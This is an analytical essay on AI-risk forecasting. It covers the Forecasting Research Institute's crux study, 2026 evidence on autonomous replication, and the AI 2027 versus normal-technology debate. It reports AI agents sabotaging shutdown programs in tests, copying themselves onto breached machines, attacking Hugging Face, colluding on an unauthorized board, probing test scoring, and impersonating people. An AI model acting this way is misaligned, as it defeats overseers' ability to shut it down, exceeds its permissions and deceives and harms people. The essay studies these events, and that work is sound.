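Two people can disagree greatly because of one question when neither can find out the answer yet. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair, Alice and Bob, who put the risk at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute also argues that no single question is likely to resolve a large disagreement, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less. Its own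 example shows that this argument is too strong. The participants could have had a disagreement like Alice and Bob's, so the finding that they didn't is informative.

The most informative question also varied from person to person. When the researchers picked the best question for each participant separately, its median value was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned and 9.53% for the skeptics, well above what any single question about 2030 achieved for either group. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each participant's best question was picked from more than 30 rough answers and will often be one whose value the participant happened to overestimate.

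The small sample also makes the rankings uncertain. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the groups at random, only a few questions kept their places, including the concerned group's top three, on alignment researchers, war and replication. Most values in the skeptics' ranking were close to zero, so small differences could change the order.

### What does it mean that the skeptics were not persuaded?

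A superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament, but not in this study, thought the result counted against the case for AI risk. He argued that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and still find it weak, its supporters should trust it less. He did not claim that the skeptics' forecasts were accurate. He would have felt differently if the skeptics had moved up to 1% or 2%.

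A participant in the study replied that the researchers had chosen these skeptics because they disagreed with the concerned experts. Failing to persuade them is therefore much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. The participant also noted that superforecasters had earned their title on political questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned experts had forecasting records at least as good.

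The objection is correct, but the result still has some value because the skeptics could have changed their forecasts and mostly did not. One of the two subject experts among them pointed out that the skeptics could have started with low forecasts and raised them by a few points after seeing holes in their early thinking. Choosing people for their low forecasts should also make a small rise more likely, because some of those forecasts will have been unusually low by chance.

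The same reasoning applies to the concerned group, though people mention this less often. The researchers also chose them for their views, and they came largely from a community that takes AI risk seriously. After they had heard the skeptics' best arguments for eight weeks, their median forecast was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. If failing to persuade opponents counts against the case for AI risk, it also counts against the case for dismissing that risk.

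The definition of catastrophe may have distorted the comparison. A reader named Ryan wrote that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. In one of his examples, AI systems seize control and kill hundreds of millions of people or more, but leave the rest alive with a tiny share of the world's resources. The definition excludes this outcome because too much of the population survives and the economy, now run by machines, keeps growing.

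The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had tried a broader definition but could not find a clear rule for deciding when humanity had lost its potential. Its concerned advisers thought the narrower definition covered enough. The researchers had also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. Both groups gave this a higher probability than existential catastrophe. The skeptics' forecast was about ten times as high, which fits their view that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. The gap between the groups remains very large.

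That answers the suggestion that they disagree only about whether a few people would survive, but it does not fully answer Ryan, because some of the takeovers he described involve no mass killing. The institute agreed that its question about AI displacing humans was a poor substitute, since a future in which people happily followed the advice of trustworthy machines would also count.

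## Have the agreed observations occurred, and did they change anyone's mind?

The questions in the 2023 study run until 2030, except the one about economic growth by 2070. By December 2026 some of the events could already have happened, but it is too early for a final "no" on any of the 2030 questions.

The autonomous replication question, which in the study was expected to narrow the disagreement most, is still open. Neither METR nor any similar group appears to have concluded that AI can do all three things the question lists, although researchers have demonstrated parts of them in tests. None of the 22 participants appears to have published a new forecast of catastrophe since the study.

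### What counts as autonomous replication?

For the answer to be yes, evaluators must conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models have three abilities:

- They can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", which means writing detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
- They can "effectively acquire resources", physical or digital, that they need in order to run and to replicate.
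- They can "successfully evade being deactivated" when people try to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues explain how to settle the question. Research papers, official reports or reliable news must show that METR, or a project with similar goals, has established all three abilities. The evidence must come from the real world or from tests that closely imitate it. Evaluators set their own standard for what is "effective". If they disagree, a panel of experts works out what most of them believe. A second panel, from Open Philanthropy or a similar group, decides which projects resemble METR closely enough to count.

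These rules leave a lot to judgment. The first ability is about planning, and a model might write an excellent plan that it could not carry out. The third requires somebody to try to shut the AI down, so an AI that merely goes unnoticed has not met it. Wesley, a concerned participant, wrote that the forecast "varies massively" with what counts as resisting shutdown.

The ten-minute version of the question had no such rules and accepted only METR's own conclusion. The concerned group's median forecast was 40% for that version and 25% for the hour-long version. The skeptics' median was 1% for both. The hour-long version also accepted other evaluators' conclusions, which should have made it easier to satisfy in that respect. The concerned group may have lowered its forecast because of the stricter rules, the extra time to think, or both.

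A moderator pointed out a more basic problem to Blake, the skeptic in the worked example of Blake and Yael. The question is about what AI is able to do, but Blake also doubted that AI would do such things without being told to. The moderator therefore suggested asking whether an AI given a harmless task, such as booking a table for dinner, would start copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

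Blake thought this would be only "somewhat useful" as a crux. Blake already found some risk of this kind plausible, and thought a limited incident might even reduce the danger by alarming people. Real physical harm would matter a little more, because it would suggest that developers were not taking the precautions Blake expected. Even a series of such harms would not radically change Blake's forecast.

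### Can AI copy itself?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *RepliBench* in 2025. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into 20 kinds of task, such as renting computers, copying a model's files and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 when it had ten attempts at each task, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving fast.

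In 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole process of self-replication. Its researchers set up computers with deliberate security flaws and told AI models to break into one, move the necessary files there and start a working copy. According to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news report, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts and a larger Qwen model in 19%. In one run the smaller model spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

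Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were installing Qwen rather than copying themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their own models' files. A strict judge could reject these results for that reason, and could reject the self-copying results because the models involved were not state of the art. To copy itself, Claude would first have to obtain its own files from Anthropic, which the experiment did not test.

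Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the self-replication test was probably the first demonstration of its kind, but he expected an AI to do worse on a company network with even moderate monitoring, because moving 100 gigabytes to each new machine would be very noticeable. A smaller model would be only somewhat easier to hide, since one with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter.

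But many machines have hardly any monitoring. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether AI could spread through poorly secured household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that a stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic said small models might be only months away from replicating on commercial devices such as smart ovens, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

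An evaluator who accepts simplified tests could reasonably say that AI has the first ability. The study's rules require tests that closely resemble real conditions, so under those rules the claim remains disputed. Anthropic's own conclusions might not count anyway, because Anthropic is a developer and a panel would have to decide whether its project was similar to METR's.

### Can it gather resources and avoid shutdown?

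The evidence on resources is mixed. In the British institute's tests, models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. The machines that Qwen took over in Palisade's experiment were also resources, and the study's rules do not require an AI to obtain resources legally. But nobody has shown an AI supporting itself for long in the real world, so the second condition is at best partly met.

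AI models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* describes experiments in which Palisade gave models simple mathematics problems and then warned them that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 trials, and xAI's Grok 4 did so in about 93% of trials. Grok 4's rate fell to 72% when researchers told it to allow the shutdown, but rose to 97% when they put the same instruction in the system prompt, where developers place standing instructions.

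These results suggest that developers cannot rely on a model to obey an instruction to let itself be shut down, but they do not show that a model could stop engineers determined to shut it down. The condition also concerns AI operating "in the wild", so disabling a program in a controlled test does not meet it.

The best-known real incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

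The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. It then moved to contain them. The third condition remains unmet because escaping notice for a week, though worrying, is different from surviving a determined attempt at shutdown. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that the world was fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, which implies that it had not yet reached that point.

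Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes two other cases. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, impersonated an administrator and used the site as a message board to work on tasks together. In the other, agents in security tests at the UK AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people, a tactic known as social engineering. Moody takes the incidents seriously but objects that the word "rogue" treats software as if it were a person and hides more important issues.

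The Hugging Face attack is closer to the moderator's dinner-reservation example than to the replication question. The agents had an assigned task and, to help complete it, did something nobody had authorized. A concerned reader can see this as instrumental convergence, because control over other people's computers was useful to the agents only as a means to their task. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so a skeptic can say that OpenAI failed to contain a hacking program. That explanation would be much harder to defend if an agent had attacked a company while booking a restaurant.

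### What has METR concluded?

In its clearest public judgment on replication, METR concluded in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through any of three routes, including "rogue replication", where an AI maintains itself, gains resources and evades shutdown. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this conclusion is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

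METR's assessments of November 2026 concern a different danger, that AI will speed up the development of more capable AI, so they don't answer the replication question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities this would require are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

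One weakness of asking what evaluators will conclude is that the answer in 2030 could be no simply because nobody ran a suitable test. This could happen if METR and similar groups spend their time on other dangers or can no longer measure what they want to. The concerned group expected a no to be reassuring, but it would be much less so in that case.

We can estimate how much the lack of a yes so far should have changed participants' probabilities. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% and a skeptic at 1% each spread their probability evenly from May 2023 to the end of 2030. After about 3.6 of those 7.7 years without a yes, the concerned participant should be at about 15% and the skeptic at about 0.5%. This evidence would favour the skeptic by about 1.13 to 1.

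That is weak evidence, and it is even weaker if the concerned participant expected most of the danger near the end of the period. The partial successes in tests make a yes by 2030 more likely than the passing of time alone would suggest. But nobody in the study forecast those partial successes, so we cannot tell how strongly they favour either side.

### Eight other questions

The table gives the decisive words of eight more questions, with each group's median forecast from 2023.

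| What must happen by 2030 | Concerned / skeptics | State in December 2026 | Criteria met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem | 10% / 20% | OpenAI has made a claim about equations that feature in a Millennium problem | Undecided |
| AI can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | 65% / 70% | AI writes most new code at Anthropic | Undecided |
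| The computing needed to match the best score on a major field's leading benchmark has "dropped by 100x within a one-month period" | 15% / 2% | No report of such a drop | Not yet |
| Developers try "to disable or destroy" an AI of their own that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | OpenAI contained its agents after the Hugging Face attack | Disputed |
| "Enforced international agreements" pause research on AI capabilities for at least six months | 5% / 3% | A company has paused some work voluntarily | Not yet |
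| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls "to 25% or below its 2021 level" | 12% / 5% | Spending on AI has grown enormously | Not yet |
| An AI writes software that is better at writing AI software "without being asked", and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | AI speeds up AI research under human direction | Not yet |
| An advanced model seeks power in a way that demonstrates "sustained deception of human experts" | 15% / 5% | Agents have impersonated people | Disputed |

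The question about developers shutting down an AI is closest to a yes. The study counts seven kinds of behaviour as seeking power, including autonomous hacking and attempts to manipulate people. The Hugging Face attack seems to qualify, and a leading model almost certainly costs more than $10 million to develop. The dispute is over whether OpenAI tried to "disable" an AI system. It stopped particular agents from operating but did not destroy or permanently abandon the model behind them.

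A yes would favour the concerned group's forecasts by 6 to 1, but it would hardly affect the argument about catastrophe. The median skeptic would put the risk at 0.20% after a yes and 0.12% after a no. A yes might be good news, because a careful company should shut down a system that behaves like this. A question about whether the company could shut the system down would have tested the skeptics' views better.

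OpenAI's pauses illustrate the opposite problem, where something important happens but does not count as one of the agreed observations. In August 2026, after the attack, the company announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, which the company said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Few people in 2023 would have expected a leading developer to pause training.

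But the question requires an enforced agreement between countries. Even a six-month voluntary pause by OpenAI would not count, because OpenAI could end it at any time and its rivals could keep working in the meantime. The strict wording makes sense. An enforced agreement would have lowered the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 9%, probably because it would show that governments could act together, which one company's decision does not show.

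The mathematics question depends on a short list of famous problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) describes what followed OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. The answer could be yes if OpenAI's claim amounts to a full solution and other mathematicians confirm it, but a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to agree that the key pieces came from AI.

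The papers also include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The proof could be remarkable if correct, but a special case would not meet the question's criteria. OpenAI warned that results not formally checked by computer might contain errors.

A yes on the mathematics question would favour the skeptics' forecasts by 2 to 1. Going by the median answers, it would also leave the concerned group slightly less worried than a no would.

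On coding, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. That figure doesn't show whether an AI can "reliably" produce 10,000 lines without a bug. Few human programmers would meet that standard, and an AI could fail it and still change the whole software industry.

METR's work on Anthropic is the best evidence on whether AI is building better AI. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung*, METR examined company data from August to October 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because the company uses so much AI in its research. It also found that AI was not yet doing this work fully autonomously, but might soon. The study's question requires an AI to act without a request and without permission, so the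 answer would still be no if AI did nearly all the work but humans approved every step.

A doubled pace is also far slower than the sudden efficiency gain in the study's question, which is a hundredfold gain within a month. In 2023 Xander, a concerned participant, estimated that AI became ten times as efficient every two years. At that rate a hundredfold gain takes four years, and at twice that rate it takes two.

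The efficiency question also has a loophole, because it does not specify whether the computing is for training a model or for running it. A developer could train a small model to imitate a large one and match its score with far less computing. That might count as a yes even if no AI had improved itself, although most participants thought a yes would show that one had.

The investment question is now clearly more likely to resolve as a no. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. The study's question uses a different dataset, which tracks corporate investment in AI, so the figures are not directly comparable. A large enough fall in investment before 2030 could still produce a yes, which would reassure both groups, lowering the median forecast to 10% among the concerned and 0.05%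 among the skeptics.

Deception is harder to judge because the question does not specify how long it must last to be "sustained" or who counts as an expert. The agents on the German wiki impersonated an administrator, and those in the British tests invented people. Neither case clearly shows an AI deceiving experts over a long period. Still, the study's organizers might never have asked about deception if they had waited for a perfect definition.

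The disaster questions have the most careful wording. For the pair of escalating disasters, the organizers excluded falls in a company's market value and ordinary drone warfare, but would count an attack by a terrorist who could not have made such a dangerous bioweapon without advanced AI. More than 80% of a panel must agree that the event would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. None of the 2026 incidents described here came anywhere near the required number of deaths, but economic damage alone is enough for a yes. A series of expensive cyberattacks could therefore lead to a yes without showing that AI could kill large numbers of people.

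### Did anyone change their mind?

The recorded changes of mind since the study are about how fast AI is improving. According to the later expert panel, superforecasters now expect faster progress than they did, but they do not appear to have published a new median estimate of extinction risk. There is also no clear record that three of the five named alignment researchers have halved their estimates, which would have reassured the concerned group more than almost anything else in the study.

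METR's work on Anthropic changed some people's views. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, collected reactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). He writes that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, but that his own views changed only slightly because he had already made larger changes. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the talks between Yudkowsky and Christiano and now works at METR, thought Anthropic's models had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

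The result surprised some people who already took the danger seriously. METR estimated a speedup of about two times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic withheld part of the analysis, including the discussion of what might slow progress, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning.

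So the finding that seems to have changed these observers' minds most in late 2026 was not on the study's list. The closest questions were about an AI acting without permission or a hundredfold gain in a month, and a steady doubling of the pace would not count as either. The finding also changed their views on timing. A person who comes to expect powerful AI sooner will usually become more worried about catastrophe this century, but none of these observers said by how much.

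No skeptic from the 2023 study appears to have said publicly that the replication tests or the agent incidents changed their estimate. O'Reilly and Moody responded to such events without accepting the most alarming interpretation, but neither took part in the study or had published a forecast to compare with a later one.

We can't infer much from the skeptics' silence. They said they would become much more worried if evaluators found all three replication abilities, and evaluators have not. The skeptics did not commit to changing their views if tests showed partial success. Some may have changed their forecasts privately, but nobody appears to have surveyed them again.

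The incidents could also have made some concerned participants less worried, as growing attention to AI risk did for three of them during the study. That attention has grown since. METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee at a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A participant who had doubted that politicians would ever take the subject seriously might find the hearing reassuring, even though an attack by AI agents prompted it.

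One of the study's questions is whether the 2022 tournament's superforecasters will have raised their median estimate of the risk from AI to 5% by 2030. Answering it requires surveying them again that year, which would also show whether the forecasters who became less skeptical about the speed of AI became less skeptical about its danger.

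## Which observations do the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology say would divide them?

METR's finding that AI is speeding up AI research bears on a dispute between the authors of two widely read works from April 2025.

*AI 2027* is a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three others. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research. During 2027, its systems advance from automating all of the company's coding to being superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, and people soon struggle to control them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

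*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. He thinks diffusion is the slowest. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports one of his examples. According to OpenAI's chief executive, 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users were using its newer models each day.

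### Two days without a disagreement

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, attended a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for a strongly held disagreement about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay on what the two sides had in common, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

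Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They agree on several points:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system may outscore the best humans on every benchmark that the leading developers were then quoting.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
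- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year people will still do most jobs.
- Until strong AGI exists, AI will spread gradually through the economy and will speed up research, but not dramatically.
- If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.

The first two points are only claims about what may happen. Two people can agree that an event is possible while one gives it a 20% chance and the other 70%, and that difference would make a good test. In the 2023 study, participants had to state probabilities, and their estimates differed widely on some near-term questions. The workshop may have missed some disagreements because the published agreements contain few numbers.

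The third point limits what anyone can learn by 2029. The AI 2027 authors think strong AGI will probably not arrive before then, so they give its absence at least a 50% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor can give it at most 100%, so the absence of strong AGI would favour the normal-technology view by at most 2 to 1. An observer who began at even odds would then give that view a probability of at most 67%. The arrival of strong AGI before 2029 would be far stronger evidence for the AI 2027 view, but nobody in the group expects it.

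The two sides disagree about what the agreed events would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high benchmark score is weak evidence that AI can do the job the benchmark imitates, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and job performance but considers it smaller, and treats RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

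Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains how benchmark forecasts can hide a disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it to arrive late because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide may still forecast high scores. But in Epoch's forecasting survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. So benchmarks may separate the two views a little, though much less than one might assume.

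According to the joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, the arrival of strong AGI within a decade would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. They say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides also promised to keep working together on metrics that would distinguish the two futures earlier, but no joint set appears to have followed. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view, which the essay doesn't specify.

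### What would change Narayanan's mind?

Ajeya Cotra, who had helped Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet, got more specific answers from Narayanan in an April 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan claims that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. For example, an AI that books travel must meet unusual problems in real use before it can learn to handle them, and customers may not want to be its test subjects. Cotra thinks AI might instead learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and then apply it to messier work.

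Narayanan agreed that several results would count against his view:

- Researchers develop a real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing" because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long.
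- In 2025 or 2026, someone releases a general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights, and that works well enough for people to want to use it.
- AI companies defer to their own systems across a broad range of work, letting them lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large amounts of money.
- In cybersecurity, more capable AI starts to favour attackers over defenders.

He would take the cybersecurity result as a sign that developers should not go beyond some level of ability without stronger precautions. Cotra also asked what he would do if a trial found that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. He said he could then support "some version of a pause" if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

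These answers are much more useful than the joint essay's list, but almost all of them concern what would change Narayanan's mind. Cotra said she would like AI to need huge amounts of data for each job, because harms would then appear in small forms first and people could learn from them. She did not say what would convince her that AI does need that much data.

Cotra's own scenario also makes one of these tests one-sided. She worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up their research and won't build a good personal assistant until later, when it is easy. The arrival of such an assistant by the end of 2026 would shift Narayanan's view, but if none appears, neither of them should be surprised and Cotra would have little reason to change her mind.

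Narayanan would probably learn little from the 2023 study's autonomous replication question, because he thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself. He argues that if weak models spread first, society can build defences before stronger ones arrive. Cotra is less sure that defenders will keep up, because powerful AI systems might work together against human control.

He also doubts that narrow yes-or-no questions can settle their dispute. He would rather have each side propose a set of indicators, then use human judgement to decide which worldview fits the results better. This would avoid many of the technicalities that spoil individual questions, but it would also give each side more freedom to explain away an unwelcome result.

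### When do the forecasts differ?

The proposed observations test four things. The table compares what the two sides expect, based on the joint essay and the AI 2027 authors' forecasts from early 2026.

| What is being tested | AI 2027 authors | Narayanan and Kapoor | When the forecasts clearly differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research automation | AI does all coding by about 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland), then reaches superintelligence in one to two years | Limits outside the laboratory prevent self-improving AI from reaching superintelligence; no date given | Once AI can do all coding |
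| Performance on real tasks | Simple failures may last through 2029, but will plausibly be fixed by 2030 and probably by 2035 | Simple failures may last through 2029 and probably much longer | The early 2030s |
| Rate of adoption | Gradual until close to strong AGI, then extremely fast | Gradual, as with earlier technologies | Near the arrival of strong AGI |
| Control of very capable AI | Other safeguards fail unless AI shares human values | Other safeguards help to keep AI under control | Once AI is superhuman |

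Control is the hardest of the four to test early. Both sides wrote in 2025 that AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. The agent incidents of 2026 therefore fit both views. They are evidence about present systems, but the two sides disagree about systems that can outthink the people guarding them.

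Research automation is a more promising test because both sides accept that it matters. Asterisk's essay notes that Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, and Narayanan told O'Reilly's audience that it would be no exception to the usual slow pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, an outline of a conference talk, Narayanan (2026) calls the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". A few more years of steady progress would therefore not count against it, and *AI 2027* also expects continuous progress.

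### How did AI 2027 do in its first year?

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall figure at about 65%, and judges that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

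AI did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, a level the scenario predicted for June.

The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. They had also published a graph with a mistake in it for one of the most important measures, the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was at 66% of the pace on the graph, but 104% of the pace implied by the authors' model.

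At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months of progress between its publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months. The rapid takeoff would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the takeoff dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their median forecasts for strong AGI had already moved later during 2025, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

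Grading a scenario this way shows how fast events are moving but not which theory is better. Narayanan and Kapoor did not publish competing numbers for revenue or computing power, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. Even a perfect score would only weakly support the claim that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence, since rapid growth in revenue and benchmark scores is compatible with both views.

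The most relevant prediction was about uplift, or how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the scenario's most important component, and noted that by AI Futures Project's own estimate it had reached only 17% of the predicted level. In a reply to another reader, AI Futures Project explained that their starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high. They had not yet seen METR's trial, in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools.

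In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, which is close to that figure, although the two may not measure the same thing. The prediction looked poor in February but may therefore prove accurate.

It is harder to say whether this counts against the normal-technology view. The joint essay said research would not accelerate "dramatically" before strong AGI, but nobody specified how large a speedup that meant. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a doubling at one company is consistent with what they expected. METR's estimate would have been a real test of their view if they had written down in 2025 how large a speedup would surprise them.

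### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

AI 2027 predicts that AI will eventually take over all of AI research, including choosing ideas and judging results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers. Because the human papers were not yet public, the agents could not have memorized the answers or looked them up.

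One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables is becoming less accurate because its data have changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, and further credit for experiments on specialized chips.

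The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But neither agent made much progress on its research question. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

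Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' early approaches, but they tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up too quickly. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. After several detectors failed, the second argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the corresponding human paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, often for good reasons, but the agents added caveats rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

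To check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes, although it found a more realistic dataset. It also had the opposite budgeting problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days.

Before seeing any results, 12 collaborators estimated the probability that a paper by the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. The median was 30%, but two gave 10% or less and one gave 95%. The agents failed. Someone who said 10% had given that outcome 18 times the probability that the person who said 95% had, so the result was a very good test of some individuals' views about current AI. The group was too pessimistic about the agents' engineering, since nine of 11 expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

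The study has some important weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also co-wrote the human detector paper. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

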